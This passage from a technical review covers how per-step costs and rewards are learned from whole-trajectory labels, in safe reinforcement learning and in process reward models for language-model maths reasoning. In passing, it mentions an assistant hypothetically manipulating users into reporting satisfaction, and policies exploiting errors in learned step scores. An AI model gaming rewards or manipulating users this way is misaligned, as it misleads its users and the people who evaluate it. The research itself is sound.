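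Another experiment suggests that copying was not the main problem. Burnwal and colleagues reduced the pieces to a single step in Swimmer, so each bag was a random batch of 128 states that all carried their set's label. The policy was about as safe as with pieces of five or ten steps. Bag size mattered more than piece length in Swimmer, where larger bags gave lower costs, but it made little difference in PointGoal1.

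### OSIL: allowing every level of cost

The unlabelled trajectories in the SafeMIL experiments came only from the top and bottom quarters by cost. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops this restriction. Its larger set, called "union", contains every recorded trajectory with more than half the maximum reward, whatever its cost. The 50 non-preferred trajectories come from the top 30% by cost.

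The main loss compares one piece from each set and always labels the non-preferred one as costlier:

−log[1/(1 + e^−(C_N − C_U))],

where C is the discounted sum of learned costs in a piece. The label is wrong whenever the union piece is the more dangerous of the two. In Walker2d that is probably uncommon, since non-preferred trajectories have an average cost of 616 and union trajectories 125. In Swimmer the averages are 155 and 110, so many more labels should be wrong.

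OSIL adds a contrastive loss, which trains the network to represent states from the same five-step piece similarly and states from different pieces differently. Without this loss, the learned policies had higher costs in every task except Swimmer. Like the variance penalty in the previous section, the loss favours similar costs for neighbouring states, so it could also make a hazard harder to distinguish from the safe step before it.

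Policy training then combines imitation of the union set with a penalty on predicted future cost. Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8 across the same six tasks. SafeDICE, with its copied labels, did about as well as plain imitation in most of the tasks. In the speed-limit tasks, the policies trained on learned costs were nearly identical to those trained on true costs. In PointCircle2 the true cost worked better, and in the other two navigation tasks the learned cost gave safe policies with less reward.

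In PointCircle2, they also replaced some of the non-preferred trajectories with random ones from the union set. OSIL still beat the alternatives with 20% replaced, and its performance declined as the share rose to 50%. This roughly matches the frequency formula, in which replacing a share q multiplies every difference d_N(s) − d_U(s) by 1 − q, so at 50% each difference is halved but keeps its sign. These errors were random, whereas a rater who always overlooks the same hazard would remove it from the non-preferred set altogether.

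Non-preferred trajectories also need to have something in common. When Burnwal and colleagues used trajectories with high cost and low reward, none of the methods learned a safe policy in the two tasks they tried. Fifty examples can't cover the many ways to earn little reward.

### PreSa: safety labels without a cost function

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025; also at AAMAS 2026) presents a method called PreSa. It trains a policy directly on comparisons for the reward and yes-or-no labels for safety, without learning a reward function or a cost function.

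PreSa first trains a reference policy π_ref to imitate all the recordings. It then scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy π makes its actions:

ψ = β Σₜ log[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)],

where aₜ is the action, sₜ here is the state without the action, and β sets the scale. If z is the average score over all segments, the safety loss is 1 − σ(ψ − z) for a safe segment and 1 − σ(z − ψ) for an unsafe one, where σ is the logistic function. Training fits the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss on similar sums, while requiring the average probability of a correct safety label to be at least 0.9 or 0.95.

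Since ψ is a sum, all steps of a segment again have the same slope. An "unsafe" label therefore makes every action in the segment less likely, including the harmless ones. The credit assignment problem now occurs in the policy, where it is harder to inspect than in the cost function.

A script labelled the segments with an over-budget rule whose limit is proportional to segment length. A limit of 20 for a 1,000-step episode becomes 1.28 for a 64-step segment, so a segment of that length is unsafe if it has at least two unsafe steps. Below 50 steps the limit is less than 1, so one unsafe step is enough, as in the any-violation rule.

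Gong and colleagues tested 38 tasks from three collections, with 10,000 pairs of segments for each task. In the table, a task counts as safe if its average cost was at or below the limit. Reward is scaled so that 1 is roughly the best in the recordings.

| Method | Safe tasks (of 38) | Reward, SafetyGym | Reward, BulletGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 31 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
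| Comparisons turned into class labels | 28 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Imitating only safe segments | 21 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Learning reward and cost, then the policy | 12 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The method in the second row is the closest of these to copied comparisons. It labels segments +1 if they are both safe and preferred and −1 otherwise, then trains on these labels with the safety loss alone. The resulting policies were often safe but achieved almost nothing. Gong and colleagues explain that many segments labelled +1 earned little reward and were only marginally better than their counterparts, which is the problem in the overtaking example.

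PreSa also failed clearly in two tasks with a simple speed limit. Its cost was 5.9 times the cost limit in Hopper and 4.1 times in HalfCheetah. The method depends on weights that balance safe and unsafe segments. In four BulletGym tasks, removing these weights raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 times the limit.

Flipping 10% of the safety labels at random left all four of those tasks within the limit. When 30% were flipped, two of the tasks exceeded the limit by 40 to 50%.

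Gong and colleagues also collected human feedback for two driving tasks. Policies trained on separate answers about progress and safety drove safely in 85% of test drives, compared with 77% for policies trained on one overall comparison. With 30 drives per method and task, this difference could be due to chance. Still, asking separate questions is a sensible precaution, because an overall comparison doesn't show whether the rater preferred a drive for its progress or its safety.

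### Grades as boundaries on a segment's score

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the rater watches one segment and gives it one of n grades, for instance from "very bad" to "very good". White, Wu and colleagues (2023) again add up the state scores in each segment. They rescale the sums so that the lowest in the data set is 0 and the highest is 1, and divide this range into one interval per grade.

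The rater's grades determine the boundaries. If the rater has called two segments "bad", five "OK" and three "good", the first boundary lies halfway between the second- and third-lowest sums, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth. The boundaries move as the network's scores change. Setting them from the rater's grades allows for strict and lenient raters, since only the proportions of the grades matter.

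If R is a segment's rescaled sum and grade i covers the interval from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability of grade i is proportional to

exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)].

The exponent is positive inside the interval and negative outside it. The parameter k reflects how consistent the rater is. With five equal intervals and k = 30, a segment at R = 0.5 gets the middle grade with probability 62%, each neighbouring grade with 19%, and each extreme grade with 0.5%. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the grades the rater gave.

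With two grades and one boundary B, the probability of the higher grade simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−k(R − B))). Low and colleagues compared the same kind of model with TraCeS. Here the share of "bad" labels determines the boundary.

More grades add information about degree. The slope of the log-probability of grade i with respect to R is 2k times the distance between the midpoint of that grade's interval and the model's expected midpoint. For the segment at R = 0.5, the slope is 12 for "good" and 24 for "very good". A binary safety label doesn't record degree, so a brief near miss and a pile-up have the same effect on training. A grade still doesn't show which step was responsible, and since the model uses a sum, 49 good steps can offset one collision.

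*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the cross-entropy loss for ignoring the order of the grades and adds a loss that treats them as numbers. The criticism applies more to a classifier with a separate output for each grade than to this model, where the loss is already higher for a prediction that is two grades off than for one that is one grade off. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the grades in policy training, based on the idea that a policy should differ most from the behaviour with the lowest grades.

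The evidence on how many grades to use is mixed. When a script assigned the grades, more grades helped in a walking task but hurt in a task with a four-legged robot. When one of the researchers graded a running robot, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight, with three runs for each number of grades. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to use very fine scales consistently.

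They also ran a study with 20 participants, who gave 14.0 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The policies trained on ratings were about as good as those trained on comparisons, or better. But participants had only two grades to choose from, so the study is evidence for judging segments one at a time, not for using finer scales. Another problem is that as the policy improves, most segments get the same grade, and the model isn't trained to tell them apart.

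Rating-based reinforcement learning fits grades to the segment's total, so its experiments don't test what happens when every state gets a copy of its segment's grade. The closest evidence covered here is for numerical scores, where Ren and colleagues found that copying usually did worse than fitting the sum. A classifier trained on copied grades would learn how often each grade occurs among the segments that contain a state. It would then grade a harmless position "very bad" if that position often precedes a pile-up, so finer grades would make the contamination more severe for the states just before the worst accidents.

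## Scoring the steps of language-model reasoning from final answers

When a language model solves a maths problem in writing, the trajectory is the written solution, and each state is the text up to some point in it. A program checks the final answer and labels the whole solution "right" or "wrong", but, as in the car example, nobody has labelled the individual steps. An outcome reward model is trained on these whole-solution labels, while a process reward model is trained on a label for each step.

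### Predicting the outcome after every token

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) copied the solution's label to every token (a word or piece of a word). They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

1. Train a language model, the generator, briefly on the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem and label them by their final answers.
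3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict after every token whether the final answer will be right. The target is the same for every token in a solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest score.

With 6 billion parameters, this system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained a solution-level verifier, which predicts only once, after the last token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier was already overfitting. The researchers suggest that predicting throughout makes the model judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, brought the solution-level verifier to a similar level, so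 much of the token-level verifier's advantage seems to come from reduced overfitting.

This comparison doesn't test the scores in the middle of a solution, because choosing among finished solutions requires only one score for each, and the verifier has processed all the reasoning by the last token.

### Two readings of a copied label

Suppose a solution has eight steps, the first mistake is in step 6, and the final answer is wrong. Copying the label "wrong" from the answer to every step mislabels steps 1 to 5 if the label is meant to mark whether each step is correct. If it instead records the outcome of one solution that began with the steps up to that point, it is accurate at every step.

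In the second reading, the score estimates a value. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the average future reward from it, which here is the probability that the generator reaches the right answer from this beginning. Each sampled solution with that beginning is one draw from this probability, so the labels can differ without any of them being wrong. The surrogate loss is lowest at p*, the share of a state's appearances that have a "right" label, which approaches the value as the number of samples grows. Cobbe and colleagues describe their verifier as a token-level value function.

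The amount of label noise depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the generator solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, a correct opening line gets a score of about 0.05. That is the right estimate of the chance of reaching the correct final answer. If the score is instead meant to judge whether the line is correct, the labels have a contamination rate of 0.95 and the score falls far below the threshold of 1/2. The low score does no harm when the verifier compares solutions to the same problem, because they all start with the same chance of success.

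### Do safety labels have a value reading?

They do only in part, because a whole-trajectory safety label also covers what happened before the state. For a state at a given time step, let F be the probability that no violation occurs from there on, and B the probability that none has occurred already. If the state contains everything relevant to the future, the past and the future are independent given the state, and an attentive rater's any-violation labels give

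p* = B × F.

Behind the truck, B is near 1 and p* is about 0.05, a correct forecast because 95% of drives go on to cut in. But once the car has cut in and is easing off, F may be 0.99 while B is 0, so p* is 0. The past then determines the label, so p* is not a value. Written solutions don't have this problem because the label depends only on the final answer, and the state includes all the earlier text.

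Recordings that stop at the first violation also avoid this problem. In other recordings, each state would need its own label covering only the rest of the trajectory, which a single "unsafe" label for the whole drive doesn't provide. Rater mistakes are errors under either reading.

Even an exact value can count the same violation many times if it is used as the cost of each step. Ten steps behind the truck, each with a 95% chance of a later cut-in, would add up to a cost of 9.5 for what may be a single violation. The value also depends on the policy that produced the recordings. A better driver could follow the same truck with little risk, but the buffer would still hold the outcomes of worse drivers.

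### Errors in both directions

Copying the final answer's label to every step causes errors in both directions. A correct step is labeled "wrong" if a later mistake makes the answer wrong, and a wrong step is labeled "right" if the answer is still correct. By contrast, when an attentive rater labels trajectories by whether they contain any violation, copying those labels to each state causes errors in only one direction.

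*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the second kind. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculates six a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, 12.

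The opposite error, labelling a correct step as wrong, can be far more common. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for single steps, called PRM800K. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in a right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. If every solution had the same number of labelled steps, copying the final-answer label to each step would mislabel at least four fifths of the correct ones. The error is this common because Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed raters convincing solutions with wrong answers. They therefore didn't train their outcome model on these solutions alone.

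### Outcome labels against step labels

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. For the outcome model, a program labelled 96 sampled solutions per problem. For the process model, people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The table gives the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of solutions with right answers that had at least one wrong step.

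| How the solver was trained | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcing right answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
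| Reinforcing the outcome model's choices | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The outcome model did almost as well as the process model, and raters disagreed too much about which steps were wrong for the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% to be meaningful. The process model also started from the outcome model's parameters, so its result doesn't show how well training on step labels alone would work.

Although the outcome model was trained on final-answer labels copied to every step, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the copied labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can produce a good outcome, for instance when an assistant manipulates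 its users into reporting satisfaction.

Lightman and colleagues then found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, a harder problem set. Their process model, built on GPT-4, selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, while their outcome model was only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process model reached 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. However, the outcome model's training set was about ten times as large as PRM800K, the process model's training set, and didn't overlap with it.

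A smaller experiment removed this difference. The large process model labelled the same solutions in two ways to train smaller models, step by step and with one verdict per solution. A third set of labels came from checking the final answers. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, followed by the large model's verdicts and then the final-answer checks. Step labels did better than the verdicts because they show where the mistake is. Final-answer checks did worst because they accept solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which the large model can reject.

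Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another final answer wrong adds little information. They explain the difference between their result and the earlier one by scale, since in their experiments too, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels performed similarly.

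These studies are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability. In a 2026 test described below, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 94.4% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt.

### Sampling continuations from each step

Human step labels are expensive, but a model can estimate them by finishing the solution several times from each step, a method generally called Monte Carlo estimation. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) call this model the completer. If it writes K continuations from a step, the step's soft label is the fraction that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

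Copying uses K = 1, with the original solution as the single continuation for every step. Sampling new continuations gives each step separate evidence but takes more computation. With eight per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 additional continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that *OmegaPRM* saves computation by using binary search to find the first wrong step. For ten steps, that means testing about four positions instead of ten.

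Peiyi Wang and colleagues define a good step by its value, meaning its potential to lead to the right answer. When they checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels from four continuations agreed with human judgements of correctness 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they sampled more continuations per step. A hard label is 1 if any of the K continuations reaches the right answer, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − v)^K if each succeeds with probability v. This probability rises with K, so an incorrect step that can still lead to the right answer becomes more likely to be labelled good.

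| Success rate v | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

A correct step in a hard problem and a wrong step that the completer sometimes repairs can both have a 10% success rate. With four continuations, both are usually labeled "wrong", and with 32, both are almost always labeled "right". Sampling more continuations makes the soft label a more precise estimate of the value, but it doesn't help distinguish the two steps.

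A process model trained on these labels still outperformed an outcome model. When choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached 93.2% on GSM8K and 44.5% on MATH, compared with 91.8% and 40.4% for the outcome model. When used as a reward for further training of a smaller model, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, while the outcome model raised it to 81.8%.

Sampled continuations remain a standard baseline. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) compares its method with one that samples eight continuations per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains its model directly on the continuations' success rate instead of converting it to a yes-or-no label, so the model predicts a step's value rather than its correctness.

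### Recent work on noisy step labels

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the first mistake found by sampling with the first mistake marked by people in ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions. Sampling placed the mistake too early mostly on problems that the completer rarely solves, because the completer fails even from a correct beginning. Strong completers often placed it too late on problems they usually solve, because they can repair the first mistake and fail only after several mistakes.

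Their correction divides a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time and succeeds in three of eight continuations from some step, the label becomes 0.375/0.4, or about 0.94. This is the same formula as the corrected cross-entropy's minimum, p*/(1 − ρ). The question alone contains no mistake, so the completer's failure rate from there estimates ρ for that problem. The correction assumes that the completer succeeds about as often from a correct step as from the question. That is doubtful late in a solution, when less remains to go wrong. The correction also raises the label of a wrong step that the completer can repair.

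Ding and colleagues apply these soft labels only from two steps before the apparent first mistake onwards, where errors in its position are most likely. They also leave out problems on which the completer does badly. Together with the correction, this raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, even though the completer had only 1.5 billion parameters. F1 here combines how often the model finds the first mistake in a faulty solution with how often it accepts a correct one.

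A language model used as a judge can supply information that sampled continuations lack. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) started with 860,000 samples labeled from continuations and kept the roughly 40% where the judge, asked to find the first mistake, agreed with those labels. A model trained on this subset found mistakes much better than one trained on all the continuation-based labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three models were nearly equal at choosing among finished solutions.

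Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the label noise on PRM800K. For each of the seven completers they tested, hard labels from eight continuations agreed with the human labels 61% to 67% of the time. This is well below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, perhaps because PRM800K has harder problems and mistakes chosen to be convincing.

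Xie and colleagues correct the two kinds of error separately. They first use a language model to find continuations that reach the right answer by explicitly revising the step in question, and they stop counting these as successes. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71% with the better of two judges for each completer. They then train a process model, replace each label that differs strongly from its prediction with that prediction, and train again. This second stage assumes that a strong difference usually means the label is wrong. They justify the assumption by saying that filtering leaves little noise, which seems optimistic when about three in ten labels still differ from the human ones.

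The results nevertheless improved at both stages. The table also includes EurusPRM, which derives step scores from answer labels alone. It fits a sum of log-probability ratios to the label of the whole solution and scores each step by its contribution to the sum. The last column shows accuracy on four other problem collections when the model chooses one of eight solutions.

| Source of the step scores | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
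|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Self-corrections removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Self-corrections removed, then relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| EurusPRM, answer labels only (first stage) | 31.2 | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, sampling plus judge | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| Majority vote, no step scores | – | 75.8% |

Answer labels alone did about as well as uncorrected sampled labels at finding mistakes, though EurusPRM, the model trained on answer labels, had more training data. The best model in the table combined sampling with a judge and used 1.5 million samples, compared with 128,000 for each model in the first three rows. Finding mistakes and choosing solutions are different skills, since correcting the sampled labels nearly doubled the F1 score for finding mistakes, but the resulting model chose solutions no better than a majority vote.

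*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies a particularly harmful group of labels, those that mark a step "right" when only a few continuations from it succeeded. These continuations often succeed for incidental reasons, such as a later self-correction, so the steps act like wrong steps with flipped labels. Hard labels don't distinguish them from steps from which every continuation succeeds.

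### Removing a step and replaying the rest

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) judges a step by whether a successful run needed it, rather than by whether it is likely to lead to success. The researchers train language models on tasks in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop), where a program reports only success or failure at the end. They label the steps of each successful run as follows.

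1. Take the next step in the run and find its dependants, the later actions that become impossible without it. Without opening the cabinet, for example, the agent can't take the clothes out.
2. Remove the step and its dependants, and replay the rest in the simulator.
3. If the task still succeeds, mark all the removed steps redundant and leave them out of later replays. Otherwise, mark the step necessary.

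A replay shows directly what happens without a step, but a failed replay doesn't prove that the step was necessary. Suppose the agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns and takes the clothes. Removing only the return makes the task fail, although the whole detour was pointless. Testing the steps in order solves this case, because it removes the trip to the bathroom first. Replay can't test steps that only gather information, so the method marks them necessary by default.

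A small model learns from these labels to recognise redundant steps. Wen and colleagues use the labels to give necessary steps extra credit and to build shorter or corrected runs for further training. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded in 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 71.9% of WebShop tasks. GRPO, a common method that gives every step of a run the same credit, reached 78.1% and 58.3%. GiGPO, which also estimates credit for individual steps, reached 86.7% and 67.2%. Removing the improved runs reduced performance more than removing the extra step credit, so the gain over GRPO can't be attributed to better step labels alone.

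Replay would be harder to use for violations. If a drive contains two, removing the first leaves the drive unsafe, so the test would wrongly count only the second as a violation. Replay also needs a simulator in which the rest of the drive still makes sense after the change.

### What total rewards can teach about steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from total rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. Their method is return decomposition, which picks the reward function r̂ that best fits the observed totals. Suppose the data are n independent trajectories of H steps from one policy, total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward function is among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

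|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ)/n).

J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, J_r̂(π) is its average total under the learned function, and N is the number of candidate functions. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often the data-collecting policy does. For a fixed error, the bound requires a number of trajectories proportional to H³, so doubling the task length H requires eight times as many.

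C compares single steps, not whole trajectories. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, and its state doesn't record earlier choices. The data-collecting policy chooses at random, while π always chooses the first action. π takes each of its actions twice as often as the data-collecting policy, so C = 2. But π follows its one trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often, so a bound based on whole trajectories would be useless.

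The proof has to show that errors in r̂ that cancel in the data also cancel under π. If r̂ is too high on one route to a state and too low on another, the same continuations can't cancel both errors. So if the errors in the totals are small, all common routes into a state must have nearly the same error, and the continuations must have nearly the opposite error. These errors also cancel under π, provided π visits states that the data cover.

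This guarantee applies to a policy's total reward, not to the rewards of individual steps. In the earlier example, adding 5 to every approach and subtracting 5 from every manoeuvre changed no total. This is consistent with the theorem because each of its states belongs to a fixed step, so no policy can repeat the approach to collect more reward. The theorem also doesn't cover copying, which uses a different loss, or any-violation labels, which are not sums of step costs.

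The coverage condition is a serious obstacle for written reasoning. The state is the entire text so far, so a model reaches the last state only by writing the whole solution. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they extend the result to learning from comparisons, C therefore essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length.

They also prove that rewarding each step by the value after it can produce a policy whose total reward is at least 1/3 below the best possible, whereas rewarding each step by its advantage keeps the same best policy. For written text, a step's advantage is the change in value from before the step to after it. The best policy stays the same because a policy's average advantages add up to its true total reward minus a constant.

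A verifier trained on copied labels can supply such differences. If its scores are 0.6 before a step and 0.1 after it, the step gets −0.5. Ten empty steps at a score of 0.6 would receive a total reward of 6 if the scores were the reward, but 0 if the differences were. The theorem still requires the estimated advantages to be accurate in the states the new policy visits, and training can push the policy towards states where they are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when accuracy began to fall beyond 400 sampled solutions per problem, probably because the search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on learned step scores can exploit such errors without reasoning any better.

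## Results when policies are trained on the learned cost

A learned cost is useful only if a policy trained on it is safe and still does its task well. Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 14 simulated control tasks with a scripted rater, but only the seven tasks with one label per episode test the method of copying a trajectory's label to each of its states.

### RLSF with one label per episode

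For each task, Chirra and colleagues averaged six training runs with different random seeds. They compared RLSF with two methods that also learn from trajectory labels but do not infer a cost for each state. Self Imitation Safe Reinforcement Learning (SIM) sorts trajectories into good ones, which are safe and earn a high reward, and bad ones. It then trains the policy to resemble the good ones and differ from the bad ones. Safe Distribution Matching (SDM), a variant they added, sorts by safety alone and adds the resemblance to the ordinary reward as a bonus. Both methods received a label for every trajectory the agent produced, roughly ten times as many as RLSF used.

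The table shows six of the seven tasks. Each cell lists the return (total reward), then the share of steps that violate the constraint. The reference is the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost.

| Task | True cost, best run | RLSF | SDM | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% | 36.2 / 11.4% | 22.3 / 35.2% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 / 0.8% | 9.4 / 0.5% | 5.2 / 6.2% | 6.3 / 4.5% |
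| Blocked Swimmer | 22.6 / 3.9% | 16.1 / 0.01% | 87.0 / 92.8% | 2.2 / 13.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 / 0.4% | 2,113 / 0.06% | 3,032 / 59.4% | 257 / 0% |
| Hopper | 1,705 / 0.2% | 1,409 / 0.3% | 1,098 / 0% | 990 / 0% |
| Walker2d | 2,947 / 0.2% | 2,783 / 0.05% | 2,196 / 1.6% | 993 / 0% |

In the seventh task, Biased Pendulum, SDM violated the constraint in 40% of steps and SIM in 49%. Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF did better than both.

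In the paper's comparison, violation rates below 1% count as equally safe. By that standard, RLSF was safe in five of the six tasks in the table, and its return was between 65% and 94% of the reference. SDM had a higher return in Blocked Swimmer and HalfCheetah, but only by violating the constraint most of the time. SIM avoided violations in the three speed-limit tasks, but its return was low.

The exception is Point Circle, where 1.9% amounts to about 9.5 steps of a 500-step episode, above the cost limit of 0. The guarantee that a policy within the limit on learned cost is truly safe doesn't apply here, because the learned cost was slightly too high in this task and so the policy exceeded that limit too.

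These results show that copying can work with one label per episode, but not that it works better than other ways of learning a cost from the same labels. Neither SIM nor SDM learns a cost, and Chirra and colleagues didn't train policies on a cost learned by fitting the trajectory label directly.

### Obstacle and driving tasks with a label for every step

The Goal and Push tasks have small obstacles and allow some violations. With a label for every step, RLSF nearly matched the best runs trained on the true cost in the two Goal tasks. In Point Goal, where the cost limit was 40, RLSF had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, compared with a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.2 for the true-cost runs. In Car Goal, both slightly exceeded the same limit, with a cost of 41.3 for RLSF and 41.7 for the true-cost runs.

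In the Push tasks, where the robot also has to move a block, RLSF stayed within the limit of 35 but earned only about half as much reward as the reference (2.7 against 6.0 for the Point robot and 1.5 against 3.1 for the Car). Copying a segment's label to all its states can't explain this gap, because the segments in these tasks were only one step long. Part of the gap probably arises because RLSF's figure is an average of six runs, while the reference's is from a single best run. This also makes RLSF look worse in the whole-episode tasks, so wrong labels don't account for all of the shortfall there.

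SIM and SDM did much worse than RLSF on Goal, but they had only one safety label per trajectory, while RLSF had 1,000 for each trajectory shown to the rater. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good the methods are.

The three driving scenarios also used single-step labels. RLSF's violation rates were comparable to those of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and far below those of a policy trained only on reward. The true cost combined several conditions, including speed, leaving the road and distance to other vehicles. A classifier can therefore learn a fairly complicated cost when each state has its own label.

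### Using a learned cost to train another robot

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether costs learned with the simple Point robot could be used, unchanged and without new labels, to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. To make this possible, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration readings out of the cost network's inputs and kept only the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles.

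| Doggo's task | Labels used to learn the cost | Trained on the true cost | Trained on the transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | One per episode | Return 2.69, violation rate 0.63% | Return 2.00, violation rate 0.18% |
| Goal | One per step | Return 1.45, cost 40.9 | Return 1.20, cost 37.3 |

Only the Circle result provides evidence about copied labels. With the transferred cost, Doggo had fewer violations but about a quarter less return, which is what an overestimated cost would produce. With three runs per condition, the difference in return could be due to chance.

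Circle is also an easy case for transfer, because the hazard is the area beyond two fixed boundaries for every robot. In Goal, Doggo barely learned the task even with the true cost. Its return was 1.45, compared with about 26 for the Point robot, so the experiment can't show whether the transferred cost would work for a Doggo that had learned the task.

### RLSF against TraCeS

Low and colleagues compared RLSF with TraCeS, which fits the trajectory's label without copying it to each state. The RLSF experiments had not included such a comparison. They ran the published RLSF code on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using eight seeds per method and 100 test episodes for each trained policy. Standard deviations across seeds are in brackets.

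| Task | Reward, RLSF | Reward, TraCeS | Cost, RLSF | Cost, TraCeS | Labelled trajectories, RLSF | Labelled trajectories, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 1.6 (2.2) | 16.2 (7.2) | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 2.6 (4.5) | 19.8 (9.5) | 3,422 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 33.8 (41.7) | 11.3 (8.0) | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 20.2 (17.0) | 11.9 (10.0) | 7,601 | 4,341 |
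| Ant | 2,221 | 2,885 | 5.8 (2.6) | 19.5 (5.3) | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,469 | 2,373 | 0.5 (0.9) | 22.4 (5.3) | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,578 | 1,611 | 20.4 (44.2) | 17.1 (4.7) | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,798 | 2,211 | 0.3 (0.3) | 24.1 (3.9) | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept average cost within the limit in all eight tasks, and RLSF did so in seven. TraCeS earned more reward in six tasks. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward and was much safer.

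RLSF often kept costs further below the limit than necessary. In the PointCircle tasks, its costs were 1.6 and 2.6 against a limit of 25, though this reduced its reward by only about 3% compared with TraCeS. In Ant, where its cost was 5.8, its reward was 23% lower than that of TraCeS.

In other tasks its results varied greatly from run to run. CarCircle1 is the only task where its average cost exceeded the limit of 25, but with a standard deviation of 41.7 over eight runs, the true average could well be below the limit. The spread is the bigger concern. If all eight runs had costs between 0 and 25, the standard deviation couldn't exceed about 13. It was higher than that in CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and Hopper, so at least one run in each broke the limit. The Hopper figures imply that one run had a cost above 100, although the average was only 20.4.

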